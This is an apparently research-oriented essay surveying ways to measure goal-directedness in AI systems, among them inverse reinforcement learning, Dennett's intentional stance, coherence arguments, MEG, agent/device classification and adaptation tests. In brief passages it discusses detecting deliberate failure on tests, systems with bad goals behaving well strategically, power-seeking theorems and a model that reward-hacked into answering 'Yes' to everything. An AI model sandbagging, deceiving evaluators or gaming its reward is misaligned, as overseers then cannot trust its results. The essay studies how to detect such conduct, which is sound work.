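The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward that the agent maximises. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, because every policy then earns the same total.

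Ng and Russell therefore treat the choice between candidate rewards as an optimisation problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. They look for a reward under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, which gives no policy an advantage, but it can't exclude a constant policy. If the action "A" always leads to a particular state, a reward for being in that state makes "always A" clearly better than the alternatives.

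Their method also assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, because people make systematic mistakes. They split an agent into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward into a policy. Behaviour reveals only the combined result, *p*(*R*) = π. Three pairs always fit, shown here for a program that always answers "A":

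| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the program |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for "A", 0 for the rest | It wants to answer "A" and always succeeds |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for "A", 0 for the rest | It wants to avoid "A" and always fails |

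The reversal in the last row works for any agent. Let −*p* be the planner that does with each reward what *p* would do with its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the reversed planner with the reversed reward behaves exactly like the original. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be trying to lose and playing very well, or trying to win and choosing exactly the wrong moves. Watching more games won't show which, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

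The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair. Any pair that fits contains enough information to produce π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three pairs in the table add only a few simple operations to that program, so they are close to the minimum length. Flipping both signs also adds very little, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

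The proofs require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language that gives the right answer a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair people would accept as a true account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to record, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs over the true account.

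People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone. A strong enough assumption about the planner makes the problem tractable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so that it usually but not always picks the better option. They resolve much of the ambiguity by observing the agent with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two rates of discounting the future. But their assumption, rather than the data, rules out a reversed planner.

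### Dennett's lectern

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) defended explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires. In what he calls the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On this view, any system whose behaviour an observer can predict reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs.

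Dennett then raises the obvious objection that the lectern in the lecture hall could be described as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing them to a chess computer does help. It lets an observer who knows nothing about the circuits narrow dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

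One objection is that this makes belief depend on the observer's ignorance. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, without attributing beliefs to anyone. A Martian could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors. But it would miss a real pattern if it didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

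Attributing to the lectern a desire to be at the centre of the world does not help predict what it will do in a new situation. If someone wheels it into the corridor, it stays there. One could still say that the lectern wants to return but cannot move. This keeps the attributed desire by changing the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows.

Dennett still counts thermostats as having goals, though as very degenerate cases. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would allow talk of goals only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A dog that chases a rabbit over a fence, through a stream and round a barn might qualify, but a thermostat would not, because one mechanism explains everything it does. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of an AI textbook, similarly says that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display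 "4" when someone enters 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help anyone understand it.

### Goals about outcomes

Another reply to Shah restricts what a goal can be about. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and will pay a cent for each improvement. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that such an agent can trade its way back to the fruit it started with and lose three cents. Under Shah's construction, this still counts as pursuing a goal, because the agent might value the history in which it made those trades. One critic objects that training would eliminate such an agent, because training environments usually grade later outcomes and an agent that trades in circles gets a poor grade.

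Another participant answered that the argument makes two claims, first that the agent cares about outcomes, and second that a competent agent of that kind will seek resources and protect itself. The critic's point about training supports the first claim, but coherence alone does not. How well training supports it depends on what the training rewards. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma only to give the same answer to different wordings of a question, it learned to answer "Yes" to everything.

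A small example shows the effect of the restriction to outcomes. An agent is in one of three rooms, X, Y or Z. Each room has three buttons, which lead to X, Y and Z respectively. The agent presses one button per step, and its reward depends only on which room it is in. There are 3³ = 27 deterministic policies.

An agent that circles from X to Y to Z and back now looks aimless. It leaves each room for another that must be at least as good, so its behaviour fits only a reward that is equal everywhere. The same is true of an agent that presses buttons at random. The restriction therefore excludes some behaviour, provided that the tester also rules out such a reward.

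But if the agent likes one room more than the other two, its best policy is to press that room's button whichever room it is in. Of the 27 policies, only the three constant ones fit a goal of this kind: always press X, always press Y and always press Z. In a fixed environment, an agent with a definite goal can therefore behave exactly like one that follows a constant policy.

To tell an agent that wants to be in room X from a constant policy that always presses button X, the tester can swap the wiring of buttons X and Y in plain view. The agent will now press Y, while the constant policy will keep pressing X and end up in room Y. The restriction to outcomes becomes useful once the tester varies how actions lead to outcomes.

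Whether goals are defined over outcomes or histories also determines what a typical goal looks like. Suppose every possible transcript of a ten-question test with four options per question is assigned an independent random utility. Each of the 4¹⁰ (about a million) transcripts is equally likely to have the highest utility, so an agent that maximises a random utility function behaves like an arbitrary lookup table. Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking instead concern random rewards assigned to states of the world. For most of these rewards, a far-sighted agent does best by keeping many final states within reach, although rare exceptions still reward twitching.

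### Goals that help prediction

A further reply turns Dennett's idea into something closer to a test. Its author grants that every object maximises some utility function but proposes to call a system goal-directed only when modelling it as a maximiser is a good idea. This could mean that the model saves time, as when someone predicts a chess program by thinking about good moves instead of working through its code by hand. It could also mean that the model is shorter. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that simulates the world and searches for the action that best serves a suitable utility function would be longer and no more accurate.

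Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a problem for the second version. Because the planner can be trivial, the shortest description in terms of a planner and a reward is never much longer than the shortest description of any kind, for either the robot or the chess program. The classification could therefore depend on a difference in length of a few characters of code.

It is more useful to compare a goal-based description with one that contains no goal and no search. Suppose an agent moves through a maze of 1,000 squares and can step in four directions. A table of its moves takes 2 bits per square, or 2,000 bits. If it always takes the shortest route to one particular square, naming that square takes about 10 bits, plus a short route-finding program. When the tester moves the walls, the table needs up to 2,000 new bits, while the goal stays the same. If the agent instead always tries to go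 north, naming that direction takes 2 bits and the description still holds after the walls move, so adding a goal would only make it longer. A goal also doesn't shorten the description of an agent that follows an arbitrary lookup table.

Shah objected that a test of this kind counts harmless systems as goal-directed. Many people without technical training can best predict their laptops by treating them as if they were pursuing goals, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. The reply was that the definition should include mice, which have goals and are harmless, and that danger grows with how well a system optimises. That seems right, and it means that goal-directedness alone does not measure danger. But Shah's example shows that the result depends on which other models the observer has. An engineer who can predict the laptop from its software gains nothing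 by adding goals. The tester therefore has to choose the alternative models in advance, for example by always comparing the goal with a table of moves.

Another commenter noted that a tester may have to work out how a new AI system behaves before they can tell whether a maximiser is the best model of it, and by then they could check directly whether the system deceives people.

### A force towards coherence

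Shah's construction shows that coherence rules out no behaviour, but Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence could still make some behaviour more likely. Grace also distinguishes between behaving in a way that an observer can describe as coherent and actually having coherent preferences.

Grace illustrates the difference with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple resolve their conflict. Similarly, a creature that twitches because its desires conflict has a reason to change, even though some utility function fits all its twitching.

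Grace's more realistic case is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then saves $1 by accepting a deal that limits the user to evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant prefers to save money and can revise its preferences, it has a reason to revise them.

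Grace expects such revisions to be small. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on 12, and is unlikely to come to value one exact sequence of trades for its own sake. It will then waste less effort working against itself and will look more goal-directed. The system's makers or competition could create the same kind of pressure.

It is unclear how strong the pressure is. According to AI Impacts, the entity has to detect the conflict, stand to lose enough to care, see the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences. Grace observes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. It is also unclear what counts as a preference inside a system. In a footnote, Grace suggests looking for whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. As a critic observed,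 this defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again.

Shah replied that Grace's argument works if the agent cares about things and those things are probably simple, but that this assumes goal-directedness from the start. The two then largely agreed. Grace distinguished systems that have goals weakly, with some drive towards something at least some of the time, from those that pursue outcomes consistently. Shah accepted that coherence could push a system from weak goals to consistent pursuit, but doubted whether intelligence alone would give a system even weak goals. Grace thought that this push probably vanishes for systems with no goals at all.

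A null policy, such as a program that always answers "A", has no conflicting desires to reconcile, so the force in Grace's argument never acts on it, yet its coherence score is perfect. Grace's argument can raise our estimate of how many systems with goals score high, but it doesn't lower our estimate of how many systems without goals do. In a hypothetical case where half of the systems without goals score high, raising the estimate for systems with goals from 40% to 80% would change the likelihood ratio from 0.8 to 1.6, so a high score would go from weak evidence against goals to weak evidence for them.

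### Why some restriction is unavoidable

Each reply rescues the link between coherence and goals by ruling something out, and each leaves a different gap.

| Restriction | Who relies on it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is simple | Shah, as the hidden premise in arguments from rationality | "Always A", with the goal of answering "A" |
| The goal concerns outcomes | The critic who appeals to training | Constant policies, if actions always have the same effects; random ones, if indifference counts |
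| The goal improves prediction | Dennett and the reply about good models | Simple devices, if the observer has no better model |
| The system already has preferences | Grace | Nothing, but the tester needs separate evidence of preferences |

No amount of behavioural data can replace these choices. To show that a system has no goal, a metric must rule out every pair of planner and reward that fits the system's behaviour, including the pair in which the system's goal is to do exactly what it does. That pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so the tester must supply the reason for rejecting it.

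Looking inside the system can provide better evidence, for instance by showing whether it compares the consequences of different actions before choosing. But someone still has to decide which internal processes count as having a goal. Formal measures of goal-directedness make this decision explicit, so others can at least check which null policies each measure excludes.

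## Measures of goal-directedness that constant and random policies fail

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) combines two of these restrictions, that a goal must concern outcomes and that attributing it must improve prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls a system goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it maximises that function. A uniform random policy always scores 0, but a constant policy can score anything from 0 to the maximum, depending on the environment and on which outcomes the tester allows the goal to concern.

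### How MEG works

The tester chooses a utility function over outcomes, such as +1 for getting a piece of cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success a system could reach on this function, the tester constructs the most random policy that reaches it and uses that policy to predict the system's behavior. The randomness avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does, and every level of success is covered so that a clumsy system can still count as having a goal. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's behavior than uniform guessing does.

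In environments where the system can see the current state, a single number β picks out each of these policies. At β = 0 the policy is uniform, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{n_t}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that the system takes at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state, $n_t$ is the number of actions available, and $\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the prediction gave to that action. MacDermott and colleagues prove that

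$$0\le \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)\le\sum_t\ln n_t.$$

A uniform random policy scores 0, as does any system whose actions cannot affect the utility. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal one. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions.

### A mouse and a piece of cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor. It sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives 80% to that move, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is

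$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50.$$

Uniform guessing gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese can be predicted with certainty, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that moves uniformly at random scores 0.

These scores are logarithms of likelihood ratios. Each trial with the perfect mouse multiplies the odds that it is after the cheese, rather than moving at random, by e^0.69 ≈ 2, so ten trials multiply them by about 1,000. Ten trials with the 80% mouse multiply them by about 7 on average.

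A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time. Assuming that the mouse wants or avoids cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin toss, so its policy also scores 0. This is the lowest possible MEG score, although the same policy gets a perfect score on most coherence metrics.

That result holds only if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. In this example the score depends only on *p*, the share of trials in which the mouse gets the cheese, and equals ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). If the cheese is on the left 80% of the time, the always-left mouse scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese but goes to the wrong side 20% of the time. If the cheese is always on the left, the always-left mouse scores 0.69. The tester therefore has to put the cheese on each side equally often.

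Small samples cause a milder problem. MacDermott and colleagues describe the estimate from observed trials as unbiased, which is true for any one prediction but not for the best one, picked by the tester after the trials. A uniform random mouse watched for ten trials scores 0.05 on average, because the tester can always find a level of success that matches its chance results.

### The choice of variables

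The always-left mouse scored 0 because the tester considered only goals about cheese. MEG also has a version for unknown goals, in which the tester names some variables and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the variable is the mouse's own movement, a utility of 1 for going left and 0 for going right predicts the always-left mouse perfectly, so the mouse scores 0.69.

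| Mouse | Goals about getting cheese | Goals about its own movement | Goals about movement and cheese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every deterministic mouse gets the maximum score. This is the problem of the trivial utility function again, and MEG avoids it only when the tester leaves the system's actions out of the variables. The formula doesn't specify which variables to include, so whether a system counts as having a goal depends largely on a choice the tester makes before measuring.

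MacDermott and colleagues write that all deterministic policies are maximally goal-directed towards their own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if it pursues something the tester didn't think to measure. They recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and not treating a low score as proof that a goal is absent.

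The same thing happens on a test with four options per question, where the maximum score is ln 4 = 1.39 per question. A program that always answers "A" has a score for the goal of answering correctly of 0 if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, and 0.05 if "A" is right 40% of the time. It gets the maximum score of 1.39 for goals about which letter it prints.

Excluding actions from the measured variables isn't always enough to make a constant policy fail. In the three-room example, the variable is an outcome, the room, yet a program that always presses button X still scores the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 per press. Its score falls only if the tester rewires the buttons.

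One theorem in the paper makes the choice of variables somewhat easier. If some variables S carry all of the system's influence on a later outcome T, then the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. A tester who worries about which outcomes a system is directed towards next year can therefore look for evidence in what it brings about tomorrow. The choice is still delicate, because the theorem also means that the score can only stay the same or rise as the variables move closer to the actions, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the variables are the actions themselves.

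### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. Wind pushes it up an extra square 30% of the time. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. They computed MEG for the true reward and for the best utility function found using a small neural network.

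One experiment replaced a growing share of the best moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the agent scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the network's function. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% they were 0.008 and 0.09. Both scores approach 0 as behaviour becomes random, as they should.

The drop at the start is surprisingly steep, since an optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. The way MEG models imperfection may explain this. MEG predicts that an agent will make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but an agent that errs at random does so as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent with a definite goal can therefore get a low score if it makes mistakes in an unusual way.

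In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally but the goal became easier, growing from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the network's function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies succeed at an easy goal than at a hard one, so success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system was trying to achieve it. The network's scores stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. MEG therefore gave a higher score to a narrower goal than to the one the agent had.

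In the top row, a search over many utility functions should score at least as high as the true one, but it reached 34.3 instead of 37.8. Training a neural network may not find the best function, so scores for unknown goals are lower bounds. These scores also offer less protection against constant policies. A policy that always moves right would probably score well, since a utility function that rewards squares further to the right predicts its moves.

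### Agents and devices

An older approach sets the goal-based explanation against a rival that contains no goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compute the probability that a system is an agent, which they describe by the function it optimises, or a device, which they describe by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many specific models. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent mixture gives to the observed actions and $M_d$ is the probability that the device mixture gives them, then, with even prior odds,

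$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

In the general theory, a goal or device whose shortest program takes ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. Like other preferences for simple goals, this penalises the goal of following an arbitrary lookup table but hardly penalises "always go up". Orseau and colleagues point out that a device program can contain a general planner, so describing something as an agent can shorten its description by at most the length of that planner. Counting computing time as well as length would weaken this limit, but if agents' planning time is not counted, everything may then look like an agent. They suggest an extra penalty on goals to compensate.

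The experiments use a simpler version. An object moves around a grid with four coloured balloons, and each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device detects only what is in front of it and stores only its last move.

| Trajectory | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
| Follows the walls | Almost 0 |
| Picks moves uniformly at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |
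| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Almost 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Almost 1 |

The random policy is classified as a device, with 92% probability, only because the agent mixture predicts its moves even worse than the device mixture does. The device mixture gave the 100 moves a log-probability of −141.6 and the agent mixture −144.1, while a uniform distribution over the four possible moves would have given them 100 × ln ¼ = −138.6. Both mixtures therefore predict the moves worse than uniform guessing, and reporting the uniform figure beside the other two would make this visible.

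A constant policy can be classified as either an agent or a device. Suppose a program always moves up, starts facing up, and happens to have a balloon ten squares above it. If the observer watches until it reaches the balloon, the paper's formulas give the agent mixture a probability of at least 1/44, which is 1/4 for the choice of balloon times 1/11 for the unknown error rate. The device mixture gets only 1/880, because the observer has to learn separately what the object does in front of an empty square and in front of a balloon. The observer therefore assigns a probability of at least 95% to the program being an agent.

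If the same program is instead placed where it reaches a wall after five moves and pushes against it for twenty more, the device explanation is favored by more than 8,000 to 1, assuming that at most two moves are ever equally good for reaching a balloon. The method detects the constant policy as long as the observer keeps watching after the apparent goal stops explaining the moves.

### Policies drawn from random rewards

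Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal by asking how typical a policy is of optimal behaviour in general. They draw a reward at random for every transition between states, find a policy that is optimal for it, and repeat. They also draw policies uniformly from all the deterministic ones. The score is

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{drawn from all policies})}.$$

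A policy drawn at random from all policies has an average score of exactly 1 in any environment. Such a policy is an arbitrary lookup table, the null policy that most remedies for coherence metrics failed to rule out, and here it serves as the baseline. A policy that chooses its action at random at every step gets no score, because the definition covers only deterministic policies.

Constant policies are harder to rule out. In the three rooms, with random rewards that depend only on the room, each of the three constant policies is optimal a third of the time but makes up 1/27 of all policies, so its score is (1/3)/(1/27) = 9. The other 24 policies score 0. If the tester shuffles the buttons independently in each room, "always press the first button" becomes an arbitrary lookup table and its score averages 1.

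Computing *G* directly is usually impossible, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to guess which kind of draw a policy came from. If the classifier gives a probability *P* that the policy came from a random reward, then *G* = *P*/(1 − *P*). They tested this on 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always stay in its current state. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed put, which optimal policies did less. Optimal policies also passed through states with more exits. In environments without such structure, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so there was little difference to measure.

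They then tried to exclude convoluted goals by sampling sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere. In a simulated taxi environment with 500 states and six actions, they trained classifiers to distinguish policies learned from sparse rewards from those learned from dense ones. When they altered 70 to 80 actions in trained taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings barely changed. The ratings also stayed the same when they swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi stayed put wherever it had before but otherwise went somewhere different. The classifiers had apparently learned to count how often the taxi stood still.

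This shows why null policies should be tested on the finished tool as well as the formula. The definition of *G* does not favour a broken policy, but the trained approximation did. Xu and Rivera report the failure and call the tests of generalisation inconclusive. They also trained a classifier on the internal activity of Llama-2-7B that could distinguish versions that had learned from one random token per text from versions that had learned from every token. This is evidence about how a model was trained, but it falls well short of showing that the model pursues a goal.

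### Would it act differently?

The always-left mouse and the upward-moving program look purposeful only while the world happens to suit them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

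The main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25% of the time. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it tries to go right, and 30% if it tries to go left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the change will try to go left.

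A mouse that always goes right behaves optimally before the change and gets the maximum MEG of 0.69, but it fails the adaptation test because it keeps going right afterwards. A uniform random mouse and a mouse with a fixed lookup table also fail. With a finite number of trials, the tester needs a statistical test because a random mouse's choices will differ slightly between the two conditions by chance.

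Someone could try to fool the test with a program that switches to the other answer whenever it learns that something has changed. To catch this, Kenton and colleagues add a second check, in which the tester stops the action from affecting anything and changes the conditions again. A system that adapted to get the cheese now has no reason to respond, but the program still switches. They prove that their procedure finds exactly the agents in a system, under strong assumptions, including that agents choose optimally under every change and that the tester can make every change needed.

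Some systems that most people would call goal-directed also fail this strict test. A thermostat fails because it would keep behaving the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting once training ends, so it isn't an agent on its own. Kenton and colleagues reply that the relevant system often includes the process that created the thermostat or policy, because the engineers or the training would have produced a different one if the world had worked differently.

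That reply would again count some constant policies as goal-directed. Sadanandan and Behzadan's medical model learned to answer "Yes" to every question because training rewarded consistency. A different reward would have produced a different model, so the model together with its training adapts, even though the finished model does not. Whether to include the training depends on the question. Someone asking what the finished model will do when conditions change should leave it out.

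Orseau and colleagues would classify some frozen policies differently. They mention the neural network that picked moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It played well even without looking ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues object that descriptions of what a system does cannot separate purpose from accident, and that a single choice between two options is too short to compress. The first objection is more serious, because an accident may not be improbable in a single situation, though it becomes so if it persists over many varied ones.

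| Policy | MEG | Agents and devices | Random rewards | Adaptation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 if the goal calls for varied actions, up to the maximum if it doesn't | Device, unless a balloon lies in its path | 1 on average if the tester shuffles the actions, 9 in the three rooms | Fails |
| Uniform random | 0 | Device, by default | No score | Fails |
| Arbitrary lookup table | Near 0 on a long test with a known goal | Device, if it reacts only to what is in front of it | 1 on average | Fails |

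### Weaknesses of MEG

Under MEG, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it, because multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves the score unchanged. This is a milder form of the problem posed by Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a simple fix, which is to make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random on the chosen utility.

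The unsigned score can still be useful, for example in detecting deliberate failure. A mouse can only avoid the cheese every time if it knows where the cheese is, so consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. On a test with four options, however, a model that is always wrong scores ln(4/3) = 0.29 and one that is always right scores 1.39, because three of the four options are wrong. A tester who suspects deliberate failure should therefore consider both the size and the sign of the score.

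The same policy can get a different score when conditions change, as when the cheese appears more often on the left. MacDermott and colleagues add that two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, since that move may lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest computing MEG under deliberate changes, as in the adaptation test, to separate goals that predict behaviour across conditions from goals that fit only one set of conditions, but they leave this for later work. A tester can at least report the score for each condition separately. For the always-left mouse, these scores would show that the apparent goal disappears when the cheese moves.

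MEG is also hard to compute. It requires running many different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough, and each update of β requires solving the whole decision problem again. The published experiments used an environment with 40 squares and ran on a laptop. MacDermott and colleagues expect that larger problems may be intractable.

MEG has practical advantages over Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, which gives a yes-or-no answer and requires the tester to label some variables as "mechanisms", the rules by which other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues show that, under the adaptation test, the same mouse counts as an agent when the diagram has these labels but not when it lacks them. Both methods still depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something appears in the model as a decision or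 a goal depends on what else the modeller includes.

### Work since 2024

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence is unavoidable because any measurement of agency is relative to prior commitments, including where the system ends and what counts as a meaningful goal. One of their examples is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, a constant policy that an observer can describe as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. Ruling out that description requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for maximum entropy, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

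*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because once a tester has fixed the variables and the conditions, whether the always-left mouse scores 0 is a matter of fact that another tester can check. Testers can still disagree about which variables suit the question, but that is easier to argue about when the variables are written down.

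Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize MEG with two examples. In one, a mouse looks for cheese where there is none, so searching looks the same as wandering. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese in a grid, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. In both cases every policy achieves the same utility, the only prediction is the uniform one, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. The result seems right if the score measures evidence of a goal, since no behaviour in those worlds could reveal a wish for cheese.

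Their point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that wants cheese, one that wants mozzarella and one that wants to stave off hunger may all do the same thing, and a tennis player may play the same way whether the goal is to win or to win by a margin. CliffWorld gives this objection some support, because the best-fitting goal there was narrower than the real one. They also argue that the method breaks down when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that such measures describe how well a model fits a system, and propose studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations with many agents.

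They also do not expect to learn much from examining a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence about larger models, whose activity during a task may be more informative than their weights.

Two other projects study language models instead of toy grids. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what its measured abilities would allow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of the model's internal representations. It adds the probes because a system may fail consistently for lack of ability, and a system with bad goals may behave well when doing so serves those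 goals.

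## Measuring capability separately from goal-directedness

A low task score, like a coherence score, doesn't show whether a system can't do better or isn't trying. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether agents that operate a computer pursue goals regardless of safety or feasibility. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, looked safe only because their limited ability meant they completed what they set out to do just 21.1% and 17.7% of the time. MEG has a similar weakness, because a mouse that wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell scores lower than one that always finds it.

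Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues try to separate the two explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $R$ is an average return, where return means the total reward on the task. $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a uniform random policy, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the best return that any policy with the system's capabilities could earn. If the random policy earns 10, the best policy within the system's capabilities would earn 16 and the system earns 13, then the system scores (13 − 10)/(16 − 10) = 0.5.

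| System | Random return | Return at full capability | Actual return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses half of its capability | 10 | 16 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Capable, but follows a constant policy that earns the random return | 10 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Broken program, no better than random | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0/0 |
| Capable, but fails on purpose | 10 | 16 | 6 | −0.67 |
| Rock that earns nothing and can earn nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

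The measure gives 0 to the capable system that follows a constant policy, but the broken program's score is undefined because it is 0/0. In practice, sampling error would turn 0/0 into an arbitrary number. For example, if the broken program's capability were estimated at 10.2 and its actual return were 10.3, it would score 1.5.

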